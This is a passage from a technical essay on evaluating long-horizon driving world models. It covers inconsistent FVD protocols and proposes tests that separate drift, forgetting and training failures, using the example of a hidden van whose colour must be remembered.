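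They plausibly attribute the decline to accumulated errors, but they ran no comparison with real frames fed back in. The diffusion model receives images of only the last frame before each pass, although the language model also reads summaries of earlier ones, so lost information could cause some of the same faults. The ratios are only a rough guide, since FID and FVD use different features and an FVD for 128 frames isn't on the same scale as one for 8.

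### Claimed and measured horizons

The longest of those rollouts covers about a fifth of a traffic light's cycle. Developers often claim much longer rollouts for their simulators. In a comparison of recent models, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* lists the generation length as "minutes" for HorizonDrive, OmniDreams and both versions of Xiaomi's own model, and as about 24 s for X-World.

The published scores for *HorizonDrive* stop at about 20 s, the length of a nuScenes clip, and its minute-long rollouts are unscored examples. The FVD figures for OmniDreams also stop at 20 s. Xiaomi's seven-camera examples of rare events, such as rocks falling onto a mountain road, last 9 s. *WAM-Sim0.1* scored rollouts of 60 s, so longer measurements are possible.

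Short footage limits these tests in two ways. The recorded drive supplies the map, boxes and car movements that the model follows, so the inputs run out when the recording does. Scoring a full minute of generated video also requires real minute-long videos for comparison. Researchers can avoid the second limit by scoring short segments, since a 5 s piece from the third minute of a rollout can be compared with any real 5 s piece. But segment scores can't show whether the street is still the same one as earlier in the rollout.

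### The missing common protocol

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for rollouts of the same length. Vista, a common baseline, has received very different FVD scores.

| Source of the score | What it covers | Vista's FVD |
|---|---|---|
| *HorizonDrive*, from Vista's own paper | 25 frames | 89.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, in tests of LongDWM | 25 frames | 174.1 |
| Guo and colleagues, in tests of InfinityDrive | 100 frames | 234.6 |
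| Wang and colleagues, in tests of LongDWM | 113 frames | 398.5 |
| *AutoScape* (2025) | 5 s segments of rollouts of up to 20 s | 629.8 |

The first two rows cover the same number of frames from the same dataset, but the second score is almost twice the first. The score can depend on which clips are used, how many there are and which software computes it.

The length of the test can also determine which model scores better. *DriveLaW* (2025), which combines video generation with planning, compared its model with Epona on nuPlan. DriveLaW had the better FVD at 80 frames, 230.2 against 239.6, but Epona had the better FVD at 100 frames, 277.3 against 296.1. *Orbis* reports a similar reversal within one model. A module that refines the output improved the score in rollouts longer than about 6 s, when the model's context usually contains errors, but worsened it in shorter ones, so a 5 s test would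 have favoured leaving the module out.

Tong Wang and colleagues point to the same problem in their review of world models as simulators. Of the 200 papers they cover, 80 list stability as a main contribution, but these papers share no protocol for measuring it. Stable might mean that PSNR stays above a threshold, that FVD doesn't diverge, or that people can't tell the video from a real one. Wang and colleagues found no analysis of how fast drift can grow in the worst case, and little comparable evidence on whether a model produces the same rollout twice from the same inputs and random numbers. Without such evidence, engineers can't tell whether a change in the video comes from a change in the model or from chance.

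Most benchmarks also run open-loop, so they miss accumulated errors. Tong Wang and colleagues would rather know whether the model's world is still reasonable after 1,000 steps, or 100 s at 10 frames a second. Zeng and Dong propose closed-loop driving measures for a similar reason.

### Four tests for four causes

A shared protocol would make horizons comparable, but it wouldn't show why a rollout failed. To find the cause, engineers can change one thing at a time and check whether the blue van reappears.

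The first step is to find a measure that detects the failure. For example, one can run the rollout 20 times with different random noise and count how often the van returns blue, then repaint it red in the starting frames and repeat. If the model remembers the van, its colour on return will depend on its colour at the start. If it returns blue equally often in both cases, the model is guessing. What-If World, one of the benchmarks that Tong Wang and colleagues describe, uses the same principle to test physics. It has 319 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differ in one physical variable, such as an object's mass.

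| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Replace the generated frames in the model's history with recorded ones | The van returns blue |
| In-sequence forgetting | Lengthen the context window, or train a probe (a small separate network) to read the van's colour from the hidden state | The longer window restores the colour, or the probe can read it at first but not by the time the lorry leaves |
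| Failure to learn | Retrain on the same clips with gradients that span the 4 s gap | The van returns blue only after retraining |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Run the old clips on the weights saved before fine-tuning | The old weights return a blue van and the new ones don't |

A test for drift replaces generated frames with true ones, but recorded frames exist only for the path the real car drove. The test therefore has to follow that path or use a simulator such as CARLA, which can render the true view from any position. The replacement must also cover everything the model carries forward. A recurrent model has to process the true frames from the start, or its hidden state will keep the errors of the generated ones.

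**In-sequence forgetting.** A longer window may not help a network trained on a short one, even if the window was the problem. A safer test keeps the length fixed and replaces one of the lorry frames with an earlier frame that shows the van. A probe for the van's colour needs a baseline, because it can guess common colours even if the network remembers nothing. If the probe can read the colour until the lorry leaves but the network still generates a white van, the network has kept the colour but isn't using it. If the probe can never read the colour, the network didn't store it, which suggests a failure to learn.

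**Failure to learn.** With truncated backpropagation in 50-step blocks, the van's disappearance and return fall in different blocks for 80% of starting positions. With 200-step blocks, the share is 20%. Engineers can test whether truncation is the cause by retraining with the longer blocks on the same clips for the same number of updates. If the van still comes back white, the gradient may not have been the obstacle. The clips may contain too few returns, or the loss may be easy to lower from recent frames alone, as in Po and colleagues' maze model. Retraining with more returns would test the first explanation, and retraining with noisier recent frames would test the second.

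The test for catastrophic forgetting is the only one that needs an earlier set of weights, and it is easy to run if the engineers saved one. The earlier and current weights should receive the same clips, actions and random numbers.

### The van, worked through

Suppose the generator has a window of 25 frames, or 2.5 s, and a van that starts blue returns blue in 6 of 20 rollouts. When the van starts red, it returns blue in 5 of 20, so the model appears to generate the returning van's colour without using its original colour.

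The weights saved before the last round of fine-tuning also give 6 of 20, which argues against catastrophic forgetting. With recorded frames in the window instead of generated ones, the count is 5, so drift isn't the main cause either. By the time the lorry leaves, all 25 frames in the window show the lorry, whether they are real or generated. The engineers then swap one of them for a frame that shows the blue van, and the count rises to 18. The network can therefore use a frame of the van when it has one, but the window had dropped them all. Carrying gradients further back in time wouldn't help this model, since no information about the van reaches the frame in which it returns, but a longer window or a stored picture of the van could.

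Suppose a second generator has a window of 128 frames and returns a blue van in 8 of 20 rollouts. The frames that show the van are still in the window when the lorry leaves. If replacing the generated frames with recorded ones raises the count to 18, the problem was in the generated history, perhaps because the van had already faded towards grey before the lorry arrived. If the replacement makes no difference, the network is not using its distant frames, and the engineers have to retrain it.

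Causes can also combine. If recorded frames raise the count from 8 to 12, and retraining on clips with more returns raises it to 18, the model had both faults, and fixing only one would have brought a modest improvement.

### Which tests researchers have run on driving models

Researchers have run parts of these tests on driving models, but no published study seems to apply all four to the same model.

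*STAGE* comes close to the drift test. In its short-horizon setting, the model receives a real frame after every 16 frames, while the long-horizon setting scores extended rollouts. But the short-horizon setting uses the whole nuScenes validation set and the long-horizon setting uses only 60 sequences from it, so the difference between the scores doesn't isolate drift. MILE's researchers ran a similar test in CARLA, cutting off the camera for part of every 2 s, but they measured driving, not the generated scene. *Orbis* provides indirect evidence, since its correction helps only after about 6 s, which suggests that errors in the context matter most from then on.

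The closest driving evidence on in-sequence forgetting is WAM-Sim's test of road users who disappear and return, which compared versions with and without stored appearances. Researchers have mostly used probes in mazes, where Deng and colleagues also separated the frames a model observes from those it imagines. There seem to be no published probes of what the large driving video generators retain about a hidden object.

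Three driving studies bear on the failure to learn, but none tests it directly. *HorizonDrive* lengthened its training rollouts from 1 chunk to 4 and then 20, and the car's heading error fell from 3.39° to 3.03° and then 2.60°. But training computed the gradient on 40 frames at a time, so the longer rollouts taught the network to handle its own errors without extending the gradient over more frames.

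Shao and colleagues extended the gradient through up to three generation steps, or 2.4 s of video. When they trained only on single steps, keeping the total at 30,000 updates, the driving score fell from 77.1 to 72.3 on short routes and from 84.1 to 80.1 on the shortest ones. The full system's scores varied by about 4 points between runs, so the gain from the longer steps is uncertain. The driving score also doesn't measure whether a hidden van keeps its colour.

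*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* saves training memory in its last stage by keeping gradients only for the final chunk of each segment and a few earlier ones chosen at random. Xiaomi reports that this works about as well as keeping them all. The extra gradients may therefore add little to video quality, but the comparison doesn't show what they add to the model's memory.

Existing studies cover the test for catastrophic forgetting best. Chang and colleagues compared a general video model with Vista, its fine-tuned descendant, and Li and colleagues compared driving planners before and after each round of new data. Neither study scored models on objects that disappear and then return. The van test would need only clips of such returns and the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.
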